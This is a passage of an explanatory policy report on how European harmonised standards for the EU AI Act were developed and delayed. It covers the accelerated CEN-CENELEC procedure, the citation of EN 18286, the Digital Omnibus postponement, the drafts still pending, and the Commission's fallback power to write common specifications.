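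The new request made more difference to the content. In 2023 the European Commission had asked for European standards to support a policy, because the AI Act was still a proposal. In 2025 it asked for harmonised standards that follow the Act's final text, and each one must list the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC may base a standard on an international one only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. They must also report every three months, rather than every six as under the 2023 request. Neither request contains a penalty for lateness.

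The restriction on international standards helps explain why the work took so long. Copying ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, would have been quick. But the European Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so JTC 21 had to write a new one.

### The October 2025 shortcut

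A draft European standard normally goes through two rounds of voting. In the public enquiry, national bodies vote and anyone can send comments through them. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on it.

In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure for the AI standards, aiming to have them available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, the organisations could also skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard.

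The second measure is harder to defend. A small group can write a good text, and other experts can correct its mistakes during the enquiry, but only if the corrections get into the text before adoption. Under the shortcut, a consumer group might point out a serious gap, and the Commission could still cite the standard with that gap. Companies that followed the standard would then have a presumption of conformity until a new version replaced it. The shortcut also weakens the Commission's defence in the Ombudsman case, which relied on the public enquiry as the public's chance to influence a draft.

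The secrecy about whom JTC 21's experts work for matters more because the drafting group is small.

CEN and CENELEC replied in advance to some of this. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said the drafts would go back to the working groups for final comments before the enquiry. They also said they had consulted the EU-funded interest groups, but did not say whether those groups agreed. There is also a reasonable case for speed, because small firms have the most to lose from late standards. They have the fewest resources to work out for themselves how to prove that they comply.

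### EN 18286, the first standard cited

EN 18286, the first AI standard cited in the Official Journal, did not use the shortcut. It specifies how providers should set up a quality management system, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and records through which a company makes sure that it follows the Act. According to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, seven weeks late, and CEN then expected to publish the standard at the end of January 2027. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks digital regulation, gives 12 July as the date of adoption and 14 October as the date the citation took effect, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

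CEN and CENELEC therefore beat their own forecast by more than six months, even with the formal vote included. If the enquiry lasted about three months, the period from its close to adoption took a little over five months, so the shortcut could have saved at most that much time.

The draft that went to enquiry defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. Providers must identify the rules that apply to them, assign responsibility for compliance, and control how they design and test their AI systems and manage data. After sale, they must monitor the systems and report serious incidents. One annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights. Providers can add these processes to a quality management system they already run, such as the ISO 13485 system used by medical device makers.

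EN 18286 covers only one of the ten subjects, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The standard sets out how a company should organise its work, but the company still needs other standards to know, for example, how accurate or secure a system must be. For more on fundamental rights, the enquiry draft referred readers to the risk management standard, which was then only a working draft.

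Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the presumption of conformity covers the requirements for high-risk systems themselves, in Articles 8 to 15, while quality management is a duty of the provider under Article 17. A company that follows EN 18286 has good evidence that it meets Article 17, but the 2024 wording does not clearly give it the presumption of conformity.

### How late the standard was

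CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 more than 14 months after the deadline in the 2023 request and more than ten months after the one in the 2025 request. The Commission was much quicker, and the standard was cited 94 days after adoption. That period includes the time the organisations took to submit the text, whereas the 2021 median for the Commission's part alone was 108 days.

The Commission reports that harmonised standards take six years on average. EN 18286, the first AI standard, was faster whether one counts from the 2023 request (just under three years and five months to citation) or from the creation of JTC 21 in June 2021 (about five years and four months). It still missed its original deadline, which suggests that the deadline was unrealistic. It was also the quickest of the set, so the average for all ten subjects will be longer.

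### The AI Act's new dates

Most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment and education, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date was 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first of the original dates.

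Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to the combination of late standards and the late creation of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Even if the standards had been ready on time, the original dates might not have held, because some countries would still have lacked the authorities to enforce the rules.

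In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the duties apply some months after it confirmed that enough standards or other support existed, with the dates in 2027 and 2028 as final limits. The duties will now apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready, although fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around.

### Whether the remaining standards will arrive in time

Danish Standards, which runs the secretariat of JTC 21, described the state of the other drafts on 10 July 2026:

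| Draft | Subject | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trust framework, part 1: logging | Enquiry until 20 August |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Enquiry until 16 July |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Enquiry finished, comments under review before a new vote |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |
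| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |

The list has no separate entry for transparency, human oversight, robustness or conformity assessment, although the trust framework probably covers some of these.

EN 18286 is a rough guide to how long these drafts still need. It was adopted eight and a half months after its enquiry began and cited eleven and a half months after the same date. The enquiry on risk management began in May 2026, so at the same pace the Commission would cite that standard in spring 2027. The standards on bias and data would follow in August or September 2027, if their enquiries opened on time. Companies would then have about three months to apply them before 2 December 2027. The shortcut could give companies longer, but these drafts are technically harder than a management standard, and disagreements could just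 as easily use up the time saved.

The 2025 request also expires on 28 February 2027. If CEN and CENELEC work at the same pace as they did on EN 18286, they would adopt the risk management standard shortly before that date and the data standards several months after it. The Commission would probably have to extend the request, as it did in 2025 by replacing the first one.

### Common specifications as a fallback

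If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act, which are technical requirements that it writes itself. In the strategy, it presented this power as a way to protect the public interest when suitable standards are missing. The power also gives the Commission some leverage, since standards organisations have more reason to deliver if the Commission can do the work instead.

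Article 41 sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

1. No organisation accepted the request.
2. The organisations missed the deadline.
3. The standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
4. The standards do not comply with the request.

Second, the Commission must have cited no harmonised standard on the requirement and must not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period". It must also tell the member states' standards committee that it considers the conditions met, consult the Act's advisory forum, and put the draft to a committee of member states.

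A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. The specifications are somewhat stricter, however, because a provider that uses another method must show that its method is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications.

The first condition has been met for the overdue standards since the end of August 2025. The second is harder to meet, because most of the drafts had reached the enquiry stage by the summer of 2026 and the Commission can hardly claim that it expects no standard. The postponement also gives the Commission more reason to wait. It does not appear to have adopted any common specifications for AI.

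Standards bodies and industry groups generally object to common specifications. They argue that officials lack the technical knowledge of a standards committee, that the Commission could avoid seeking consensus by setting deadlines nobody can meet, and that European rules could diverge from international standards. The AI request partly supports the second argument. In June 2025 the Commission set a deadline that the standards organisations had already said they would miss, and missing it satisfied one of the conditions for the Commission to write the specifications itself. There is no evidence that the Commission intended this, and it has not used the power. The argument about expertise is less persuasive, because the Commission could hire many of the same experts. Common specifications would also be public and free to read, and member states would vote on them directly.

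The Commission has meanwhile tried to extend the fallback to other products. In 2025 it proposed amending seven regulations, including those on machinery, batteries and protective equipment, with regard to common specifications. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that the changes were still being negotiated in March 2026.

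### The plan to replace Regulation 1025/2012

In July 2025 the Commission completed the evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 that it had promised in the strategy. In October 2026, the month it cited EN 18286, it proposed replacing the regulation. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the new law. Until it applies, the existing rules remain in force, including the 2022 amendment on voting.

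The AI request suggests that stricter deadlines alone would achieve little. CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, and the Commission's only remedy was to write the standards itself, which would have meant starting again on ten difficult subjects. A deadline would be more useful if the Commission agreed it with the drafters and checked progress early enough to send more experts or narrow the request. The work would have been difficult under any procedural rules, because the Commission requested the standards in 2023, while the text of the law they were meant to support was still changing.
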